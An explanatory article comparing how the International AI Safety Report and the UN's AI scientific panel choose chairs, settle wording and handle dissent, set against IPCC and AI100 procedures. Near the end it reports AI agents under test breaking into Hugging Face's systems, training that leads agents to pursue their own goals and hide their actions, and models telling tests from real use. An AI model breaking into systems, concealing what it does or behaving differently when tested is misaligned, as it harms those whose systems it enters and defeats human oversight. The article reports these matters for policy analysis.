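# Who chairs the international scientific panels on AI: the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel

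## What a scientific assessment panel is and what its chair decides

Two international bodies assess the science of artificial intelligence for governments. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) has a single chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the British government commissioned. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) in August 2025, and the panel's 40 members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs in March 2026. Both bodies cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model.

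A scientific assessment is a report that evaluates existing research for policymakers and contains no new research. Its authors judge how strong the evidence is on each question and how far researchers agree. The IPCC's rules of procedure (2013) describe the essence of an author's task as "synthesis of material drawn from available literature". IPCC authors must use calibrated terms for uncertainty and set out rival views that have significant scientific support, with the arguments for each.

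Governments could do some of this reading themselves, but ministries in other countries would give little weight to their summaries. A joint assessment gives negotiators with different interests the same account of the facts. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this case to the new UN panel in March 2026, in remarks published by Global Issues as *‘The world is looking to you for clarity’* (2026). He spoke of "how quickly fear can take hold when facts are missing or distorted" and of the need for a shared understanding while geopolitical tensions rise. The hope is that many policy disputes are really disputes about facts. Some are, but deciding which facts belong in a summary and how firmly to state them also takes judgement, and the chair may be one of the people who make those decisions.

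How much a chair can do depends on who chooses the chair, who picks the authors, who settles disputed wording, and whether the panel may recommend policy. A chair who picks the authors shapes the range of opinion before drafting begins. A chair with the last say on wording can decide how alarming a finding sounds. Some panels have to be policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that they give evidence that bears on policy without recommending any. Chairs of these panels have to keep their personal policy views out of the text.

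### Election and authorship at the IPCC

The IPCC's members are countries. In its documents, "the Panel" means government representatives meeting in plenary, and they take all major decisions about the organisation and its work, according to the IPCC's *Principles and Procedures*. Scientists write the reports in three working groups, each with its own co-chairs and elected committee, or bureau.

Governments also elect the chair. Most recently, in Nairobi in July 2023, they elected a central Bureau of 34 people, including the chair, three vice-chairs and the working groups' co-chairs (IPCC, 2023). The IPCC listed four candidates for chair with their nominating countries: Thelma Krug (Brazil), Debra Roberts (South Africa), Jim Skea (United Kingdom) and Jean-Pascal van Ypersele (Belgium). Skea, a professor of sustainable energy at Imperial College London, beat Krug by 90 votes to 69 in a run-off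 (Down To Earth, *Scotsman James Skea elected new IPCC chair in Nairobi*, 2023). The chair serves for a whole assessment cycle, which in Skea's case is the seventh.

The bureau of each working group, not the chair, chooses who writes the main volumes. It selects from the experts that governments and observer organisations nominate and from others whose publications it knows. It has to aim for a range of scientific views, regions and previous experience and for a balance of men and women, with at least one author from a developing country and normally two or more. It reports to the governments afterwards on how far it succeeded. The chair helps choose the writers of only one document, the Synthesis Report, which draws together the volumes of a cycle. The chair leads that report's writing team and nominates its members, but the Bureau has to agree to them.

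Governments endorse the finished texts in three different ways, and the IPCC gives each an ordinary word with a technical meaning:

| Term | What governments do | Main text concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing its lines | The full chapters |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report |
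| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | The summaries for policymakers |

Before any of this, experts review a first draft, experts and governments review a second, and governments comment again on the summary. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025), from a reporting service that follows UN environmental talks, describes the same sequence, so the procedure is still in force. The process is slow, and for the Synthesis Report the rules set aside five to seven working days of plenary to get through a summary of five to ten pages and a longer text of 30 to 50.

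Lead authors are responsible for the chapters, but once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may only correct grammar, make small edits and bring it into line with the summary. An IPCC (2024) fact sheet repeats this rule. The politically negotiated summary can therefore lead to changes in the scientific chapters, which can look backwards, but the session is also supposed to consult the coordinating lead authors, who head the chapter teams, to keep the summary true to the chapters.

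The IPCC may not recommend policy. Its rules call for summaries that are "policy-relevant but policy-neutral", but it can still assess whether governments are doing enough. A key finding of its 2023 Synthesis Report is that the pace and scale of climate action are "insufficient to tackle climate change". Governments approved this finding, which criticizes their efforts but does not tell them which tax or ban to adopt.

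### One sentence in Madrid

The summary is the part that people quote. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the last stage of an IPCC report, traces the summary's sentences into ministers' speeches, press coverage and negotiating papers. Delegates will spend hours on a single adjective because they know the summary will be used this way.

The best-known case dates from November 1995, when Working Group I, which covers the physical science of climate, met in Madrid for three days to approve its summary. John Houghton, a British scientist, chaired the session. The draft stated that the balance of evidence suggested a human influence on global climate. This was a major change, because five years earlier the IPCC had thought unequivocal detection of such an influence unlikely for a decade or more. The Saudi delegates objected that "balance of evidence" was far too strong. Delegates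 argued over the sentence for well over an hour. They tried "weight" and "preponderance" in place of "balance", and "points to" or "indicates" in place of "suggests". They also considered "appreciable", "detectable" and "measurable" to describe the influence.

According to the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution and climate science, the delegates reached agreement close to midnight. They had missed dinner, the translators had gone home and the conference centre was about to shut. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC as a whole, had hardly spoken in the open session but had been talking privately with every faction. The British delegate mentioned the word "discernible" to Bolin, who then proposed saying that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. The delegates applauded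 and accepted the sentence.

Bolin, as chair, could not impose the wording "discernible human influence". He contributed trust, timing and the word "discernible", which means only that the influence can be detected, whether or not it is large. *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding*, the abstract of a later talk, credits Bolin with "a critical role" in winning acceptance from all the government delegates.

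The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth criticized the chairing in Madrid. In his note on the session, *Some impressions of the IPCC Working Group I 1995 Final Fifth Plenary*, he wrote that Houghton "panicked" and that the Saudi wording prevailed in the last few hours despite overwhelming support for alternatives. He also thought that because delegates approved each word separately, nobody looked at the document as a whole. The charge about Saudi wording does not quite fit the disputed sentence, which kept "balance of evidence", the phrase the Saudi delegates had attacked. Elsewhere in the summary, the delegates never reached agreement and settled for a footnote recording the dissent of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which the two countries later asked the IPCC to withdraw.

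At a UN climate conference in Geneva in July 1996, Bolin defended the sentence by pointing out that governments themselves had agreed on it after extensive discussion (IPCC, *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2*, 1996). Line-by-line approval tends to soften a finding, but it also makes it awkward for the same governments to disown the finding later.

Governments still bargain over the summaries. In March 2023 delegates from 195 countries met to approve the summary of the latest Synthesis Report, and The Japan Times (2023) reported that China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among those that significantly altered it. Quartz reported that Saudi delegates resisted a Finnish proposal to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, and that Norwegian delegates weakened language on cutting emissions. Both outlets relied on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the only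 news organisation with access to the session. Its reporters could not enter the huddles where delegates worked out the details, so the public record of who changed what is incomplete.

### Two panels on AI without line-by-line approval

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from October 2023 to September 2024, operated under nearly opposite rules. Guterres convened it to "advance recommendations" on the international governance of AI. ITWeb Africa's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN's AI advisory body* reported that the UN appointed both co-chairs: Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google-Alphabet. The members settled the text among themselves. Their final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), represents "a majority consensus", and no member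 had to endorse every point. It contained seven recommendations, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. One was for an international scientific panel on AI, and the present UN panel grew from that proposal.

The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* listed Manyika's post at Google, and ITWeb Africa put "Google exec" in its headline. The advisory body made only a general statement that all its members took part in their personal capacity, not as representatives of their organisations. Manyika therefore did not speak for Google, but was still one of its senior executives, and Google still had a commercial interest in the rules under discussion. Artigas held government office when appointed, which raises a similar question about a state's interests.

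Governments have no part in choosing the chair of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed the study, and Stanford accepted it in 2014, with a plan to reassess the field every five years for a century. A standing committee of AI experts, now chaired by Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, frames the questions and, according to AI100's site, recruits a new study panel for each report. For the third report, the committee commissioned a panel under Michael Wooldridge, a professor at the University of Oxford (Stanford HAI, *AI100*, 2026). In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) recall that for the first report the committee recruited Peter Stone as chair, then worked with him to choose the 17 members. So an AI100 chair can directly help choose the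 authors, whereas the IPCC's chair does so only for the Synthesis Report. Grosz and Stone concede that haste left the first panel less diverse in geography and discipline than they had wanted.

The study may also recommend policy. In the founding memo, *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) asked each panel for "assessments and recommendations", and the first panel addressed some of these to policymakers.

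When no governments or second body have to approve the text, much depends on what the panel itself considers reasonable. The first panel deliberately gave little weight to positions it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, and in 2018 Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as science fiction. The third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, came out in November 2026. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 of the report's takeaways, including that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging". In a talk on the report at Stanford that month, Wooldridge asked why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go. Governments reviewing the text line by line would hardly have predicted it better, but the episode shows how much a report can depend on which views a chair and a few colleagues treat as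 extreme.

### Timeline of the two main bodies

- November 2023: the British government announces what becomes the Safety Report.
- May 2024: interim Safety Report.
- January 2025: first full Safety Report.
- August 2025: the General Assembly creates the UN panel by resolution 79/325.
- February 2026: second Safety Report.
- 3 March 2026: the UN panel elects its co-chairs.
- 1 July 2026: the UN panel's first publication, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).
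- 2027: the UN panel's first full annual report is due.

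## Yoshua Bengio as chair of the International AI Safety Report

The British government chose the chair of the Safety Report itself, without an election or an open call for candidates. On 2 November 2023, the second day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it announced that it had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at the summit had agreed to support such a report, and Britain, as host, appointed the chair. The government cited Bengio's Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

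Bengio emphasizes the other governments more in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, where he writes that he was "given the responsibility" as part of an international mandate from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The two accounts are compatible, since the countries backed the report and one of them chose its chair.

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. In January 2025 he was also scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal, according to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. By February 2026, according to the launch press release in Vietnam Investment Review (2026), he was an adviser to Mila and scientific director of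 LawZero. He set up LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 to develop safer AI. He therefore has a professional stake in research on safeguards, one of the subjects he assesses. The report prints his affiliations, so readers can at least take this into account.

### The rules of February 2024

The chair's powers come from a short set of rules, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). In a press release the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, UK ministers credited the IPCC, among others, with inspiring the rules. The report and the IPCC share principles such as objectivity and openness about disagreement, but they differ greatly in authority.

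The chair of the Safety Report makes the final decisions on its scope, the members of its writing group and its content, "including wording in the final version". He also appoints the senior advisers. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate, advises him. It should meet at least twice for each report, with him as chair. The secretariat recruits the writers he has approved, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the edits and advises him on making the text useful to policymakers. The report may not contain policy recommendations.

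Official descriptions have sometimes overstated the panel's role. In the press release, Bengio said of the report that the countries behind the summit's declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the UK government's web page for the interim report, says the panel oversaw the work, although the rules give that job to the chair.

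The difference matters when somebody objects to a sentence. The interim report says in its conclusion that the worst outcomes could include "even humanity losing control over general-purpose AI systems". If a panel member had found this too alarming, they would have raised it at a meeting or in written comments, which the secretariat would have passed on. Bengio and the secretariat would have had to look for wording that the whole panel could accept, and if they failed, Bengio would have decided. The panel would next have seen a near-final version. A member who still disagreed could have asked for a note in a footnote or an appendix, but the sentence would have stayed as Bengio left it.

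No government gets a vote or a veto at any point, so the chair can cut short the kind of argument that Saudi delegates kept up in Madrid. A dissatisfied government nominee can at most get an objection printed.

### The Irish objection

One panel member has used the right to dissent in a separate section. The interim report, Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, has a page of "Differing views", and both entries are by Ciarán Seoighe, then deputy head of Science Foundation Ireland, the country's research funder. He wrote them though he supported the project. Shortly before publication, he told the Business Post that the report was crucial to avoiding a late rush to regulate, in an interview published as *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*.

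In his first note, Seoighe called the report's tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the report described the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take it less seriously. In his second note, he wanted later editions to examine the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, along with the range of regulatory approaches to these risks. He also wanted them to cover human rights assessments done before AI systems go into use, and called leaving these out a significant omission.

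It is hard to say who was right about the tone, because no study could settle it. The conclusion mentions unemployment, terrorism and loss of control, but it also says that experts disagree about how likely these are, and it lists benefits first. At least some press coverage emphasized the uncertainty rather than the gloom, such as Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Seoighe was also one of 32 panel members. Still, one would expect a chair's own outlook to affect the tone in particular, and tone is where a chair with the last word is hardest to check.

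One passage in the January 2025 edition reads like an answer to him. The key findings end with a warning that uncertainty about AI can "evoke fatalism" and a reminder that people's choices will decide the outcome. There is no record of whether Seoighe's note prompted this. He had also asked for broader coverage, but the 2026 edition has a narrower scope and leaves human rights and fairness largely to other assessments. He stayed on the panel, and in January 2025 he described his role to Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts.

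Neither full edition has a section of differing views. Any recorded dissent would have to be in a footnote.

The 2024 rules applied only to the interim report and the January 2025 report, and they called for a review before any further reports. The rules are on the UK government's web page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), which records only one change up to July 2025, to the list of panel members. By then the page already covered the second report, but it still presented the 2024 document as the governing text. The page shows no formal revision of the rules for 2026.

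The practice in 2026 was much the same. In the second full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel gave "technical feedback only", that the chair had ultimate responsibility, and that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. This description is more collegial than the 2024 rules, which let the chair overrule the team.

### From the interim report to the second edition

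The interim report took six months. Each full edition had more contributors than the one before. The second full edition is shorter than the first because Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope. The page counts below exclude glossaries and references.

| Edition | Experts | Who nominated the panel | Main text | Main finding on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, EU, UN | About 80 pages | AI already causes some harm; experts do not agree on how likely the extreme risks are |
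| First, January 2025 | 96 | 30 countries, EU, OECD, UN | About 210 pages | Several harms are well established; evidence of further risks is gradually emerging |
| Second, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, EU, OECD, UN | About 145 pages | Real-world evidence for several risks is growing |

The trend is clearest for biological weapons. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), cited as new evidence one major company's decision to raise its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium". A year later, several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. The 2025 edition also reported that AI's hacking capabilities were advancing and that state-sponsored groups were exploring them. By 2026, there was more evidence of attackers using AI in real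 operations.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report found broad consensus that AI at the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. Experts' views on whether this would happen in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely. The 2026 report added that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which affects all such judgements because developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

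The 2025 report also named the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may adopt measures that prove useless, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may act too late. The second edition kept this dilemma as its central theme.

A yearly report soon goes out of date, so the International AI Safety Report had two short Key Updates between its full editions. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The second followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

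Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which had sections in the 2025 edition. In his foreword, Bengio explained that the change followed extensive consultation and that a narrower report would complement the new UN panel. This was a reasonable division of labour, but it also shows how much influence comes with setting the scope, since someone who read only the 2026 edition might think bias was no longer a scientific question about AI safety.

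### The missing signature

The United States was the only country to drop out between the two full editions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nominating nations, including every other country from the 2025 edition. As late as July 2025, the panel still had an American member, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of members.

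When the report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to sign the final version, though he said American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, so there is no official explanation.

The officials had read drafts, so they may have objected to the findings, but a general US retreat from international bodies explains the decision at least as well. In September 2025, the United States opposed "any and all multilateral AI governance initiatives" at the UN Security Council, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In January 2026, weeks before the report appeared, the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization.

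The US refusal did not change the report's text. The 2024 rules do not require governments to sign anything, so no government can block publication by refusing. But the refusal weakened the report's standing, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the US government no longer endorses the report.

### Should the chair have the last word?

The best argument for the arrangement is speed. The writing period for the first full report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published in January 2025, OpenAI released early test results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models at programming and at abstract and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note in his own name, saying that AI had become more capable since the writing ended. He admitted that he was among the experts who had thought one of these results was out of reach. The IPCC could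 hardly have added such a note to a summary that governments had already approved.

A single editor can also keep a long text consistent, which Kevin Trenberth thought nobody had done in Madrid. Experts disagree so much about AI that if 30 governments had needed to approve the text, it might have been cut to the few statements none of them objected to.

The main worry is bias, because Bengio chooses the people who write the report and has publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI, which his fellow laureate LeCun dismisses. The lists of contributors are fairly reassuring. Hinton and Stuart Russell, who share Bengio's concern, were senior advisers to both full editions, but so was Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Narayanan's frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group. A chair who wanted only agreement would not have appointed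 Narayanan and Kapoor. But Bengio chose them, and another chair could choose differently under the same rules.

Mila, an institute Bengio founded, also helps to run the process by supplying staff to the secretariat, which is supposed to advise the chair independently. In 2026, five of the secretariat's 14 named members came from Mila and nine from the UK AI Security Institute. The year before, two of the ten members came from Mila.

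The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended nearly the reverse for the UN panel, in order to win governments' support. An advisory council could attach dissenting footnotes to the annual report, and could amend its wording if two thirds of the council agreed. The council would also approve the final text, by consensus if possible. The American case suggests that governments' support might be worth some delay, since the United States had approved nothing and could simply leave.

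On balance, giving the chair the final say seems justified while the technology changes this fast, as long as dissent is published and the chair is replaced from time to time. The 2024 rules guarantee that dissent is published, but they don't cover how to choose or replace a chair, or how long the chair serves.

### An expired term and no permanent home

In January 2025 the British government announced that Bengio would continue as chair "for 2025" and that Britain would provide the secretariat until the report had a suitable long-term international home. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) page adds that the government had agreed this with the participating countries, so other governments had some say this time. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about a month after the announced extension ended, with Bengio still chair.

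The government's pages on the report do not mention a third edition or a chair for one, but the government now leaves news about the series to the report's own website.

No new host had been found by the time of the second edition, and the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the IISD, a Canadian research institute that reports on UN policy. In 2025 the British government had expected the choice to be informed by talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact and by talks within the network of national AI safety institutes. The UN has since created its own panel, which probably makes it a less likely host.

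The summits for which Bengio and colleagues prepare the report have no permanent organisation either. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing that Bengio co-wrote, points out that the summits have hosts through 2028 but still depend on informal arrangements and an ad hoc secretariat.

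## Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as elected co-chairs of the UN panel

Under resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They may also elect up to three vice-chairs, with geographical and gender balance in mind.

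The resolution gives the co-chairs one job of their own, which is to report to the General Assembly on the panel's work and hear governments' views up to twice a year. It doesn't give them the power to choose authors or settle wording, which Bengio had under the British rules for the Safety Report. The panel has to produce one policy-relevant but non-prescriptive report a year and can add thematic briefs. Its remit excludes military AI.

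### From open call to election

Anyone could apply for a seat between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* required an online form and a CV of at most three pages. More than 2,600 applications came from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* names the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union as the bodies that reviewed the candidates.

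Guterres then had to recommend 40 people. He could not pick UN staff or more than two people with the same nationality or employer, and he had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. His list had 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. He announced it on 4 February 2026, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reported.

The General Assembly approved the whole list on 12 February by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay and the United States voted against the list, which included two Americans. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 UN members did not vote. No country had demanded a vote on the resolution itself the previous August, but this time the United States did. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to *General Assembly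 Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technology. Neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue can regulate anything, but a report that governments accept as authoritative could lead to regulation.

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The FAQ names no other candidates and gives no vote count. In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page listed two co-chairs and no vice-chairs, which the resolution allows. Neither the resolution nor the FAQ specifies how long the co-chairs serve. Every member's appointment ends on 11 February 2029, so the co-chairs cannot stay on after that unless the Assembly reappoints them.

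Ressa is a journalist who reported from Southeast Asia for CNN before she co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news site. She shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and is a professor at Columbia University. Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, an otherwise hostile essay, credits her journalism with documenting how online platforms amplify disinformation and help authoritarian governments control what people read. In June 2026, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), she told the General Assembly that she had received an average of 90 hate messages an hour, followed by court cases. She also said that her government was no longer trying to jail her.

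Ressa is a journalist, which is unusual for someone leading a scientific assessment, but much of the job is getting specialists to agree on sentences that outsiders can understand. She also has experience with a kind of harm that Bengio has hardly studied.

### How 40 members agreed on a text

The panel had less than five months between its appointment and its first deadline. At the June briefing, the co-chairs explained how the members had organised themselves. They formed seven working groups:

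- AI science and its likely course
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management and governance

Members ranked the groups and joined the ones that suited their expertise. A volunteer facilitator in each group kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and took problems to a weekly meeting of the whole panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the text. Any member could attend any group's meetings and read its drafts.

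In April the members met in person in Madrid, where they settled the report's structure and scope. They also formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. The editorial group met weekly and was open to everyone. By then most members had two or three meetings a week. Ressa said they had "roughly a month to argue this all out".

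If a member had objected to the report's central warning, that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, they might have preferred "have not kept pace", which describes only the past. They could have offered evidence and challenged the wording in the working group that drafted it, even if they belonged to another group. If the group had failed to agree, its facilitator could have taken the dispute to the plenary. Close to the deadline, the editorial group would probably have handled it. Every member then had time to read the whole report and give it a "go" or a "no-go". The panel would have printed the objection at the end of the report, but "cannot" would have stayed if most members supported it.

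The members devised this final step in Madrid because they worried that one person could hold up the whole report. The sign-off was over by the time of the briefing, and nobody had refused.

Co-chairs don't make the decision at any point in this process, so Bengio has to persuade people. He has more influence than an ordinary member of the 40-person panel, since he is by far its best-known scientist and he and Ressa speak for it in public, but members who disagree with him can outvote him.

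The weak point is how little readers can learn about disagreements. Ressa assured the Assembly that dissent "stays visible", which may be true inside the panel. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the published text presents a smooth consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point". They want the panel to explain what counts as consensus and to publish summaries of its meetings. Bengio spoke of keeping statements that "a sufficient majority" supported, but he gave no number.

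Ressa told governments that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 people who have to agree move towards the centre. Her explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The same pressure to agree could also have weakened claims about AI's benefits, which she said members from developing countries had been keen to include.

### What the preliminary report found

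Besides the warning about safeguards, the main message on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page is in effect the Safety Report's evidence dilemma. Ressa told the British delegation that the panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Because the two reports share a source and a chair, their agreement on this is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

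The UN report covers more topics than the Safety Report's 2026 edition. It warns that AI power is concentrated in a few rich countries and companies. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* quotes a passage saying that countries that depend on foreign models and data centres may have little say over how safe the systems are or how well they suit local needs. Developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Children need special protection, including from sexual exploitation. According to Bengio, the report also discusses AI agents, which act without a person checking each step, and briefly mentions AI systems that could design their own successors.

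The panel also warns that many safety assessments come from the companies that build the systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rest heavily on the same kind of evidence, such as benchmark scores. This is hard to avoid when the companies do much of the testing, but the panel could at least have explained how it corrects for it. Tucker and colleagues also object that the report prioritizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covers the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They don't doubt anyone's integrity, but they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members.

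The same question came up again over the first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released on 21 September 2026. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel found that stopping this breach did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable agents. The panel saw the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

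In June, Ressa had mentioned several subjects the panel was considering for briefs, including the environment, child safety, governance instruments and financial markets, but not loss of control. A body meant to give early warning should be free to change its plans when a breach like this happens. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this case first and why it framed the breach mainly as a fault in the model. They see an ordinary failure of security and corporate oversight, for which the law already provides liability. The panel did discuss both, so the dispute is largely about emphasis. The co-chairs had not explained in June who would choose the subjects, and this one is close to Bengio's research at LawZero.

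### A role for governments

Negotiators disagreed from the start about how independent the panel should be from governments. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the negotiations in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a "tenuous link" through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more involvement in nominating experts. Developed countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

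Both sides had valid concerns, since governments may ignore a report they had no part in, and a panel that answers to governments may leave out anything that embarrasses them. The developed countries got most of what they wanted, because the text does not need any government's approval.

Ressa described the same dispute differently, telling the Assembly that independence had been contentious because the Global South knows what it means to depend on systems it did not build. That explains why developing countries wanted independence from technology companies, which nearly everyone supported, but it leaves out that they also wanted a closer link to governments.

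In July, Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries. States have no formal power to do so. The resolution contains no approval step, and according to the FAQ the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. Governments do have indirect power. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its session beginning in 2027. The panel also needs money for its meetings, and at the briefing Bengio asked governments to keep funding them.

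Governments used the same briefing to say what they wanted in the report. The developing countries' bloc, which has more than 100 members, asked whether it would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped for practical ones. India warned against policy prescription and wanted benefits to get as much attention as risks. Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it.

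Some members are close to their own governments. Ukraine abstained in February because it considered the Russian member Andrei Neznamov's links to Russian institutions a potential conflict of interest. Its representative said he managed a leading state-owned bank, but according to the panel's list, he is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and also chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Both serve on the panel in a personal capacity but keep their other jobs.

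Influence could also come through the secretariat. Oweke writes that member states did not want to entrust it to the UN's digital office, which has its own interests, and preferred to draw on several agencies. The head of that office still coordinates it, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. According to the FAQ, the secretariat may only provide support and may not direct the scientific work.

Clear published rules would settle some of these doubts. The IPCC's member governments agree its rules in plenary, but the resolution doesn't set out how the UN panel should write its own. Oweke attributes this to governments failing to agree on detailed principles and adopting a vague text instead. In February, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how to use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the procedures. In June it asked whether the methodology would be public and how members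 and non-members had shared the drafting. The co-chairs answered neither question at the meeting, though governments could also get written replies.

### Donors, employers and declarations of interest

The resolution provides for a secretariat within the UN's existing resources and encourages voluntary contributions, which must be public "in the interest of full transparency". The preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, no conditions and no breakdown between money and in-kind help. They add that this is not evidence of capture, but readers can't judge a donor's influence without knowing whether it paid for one meeting or half the budget. The article discloses that one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that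 proposed the panel, and that their publisher has received Omidyar money.

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies, and the panel's list shows members at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. He doubts that the panel can shield them from their employers' influence, since some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. There is a case for including them, because much of the knowledge about advanced AI is inside such companies, and four people cannot outvote the other 36. Their position was more delicate in September, when the panel assessed a breach by agents from OpenAI, a rival of Google and Meta in which Microsoft holds a large stake.

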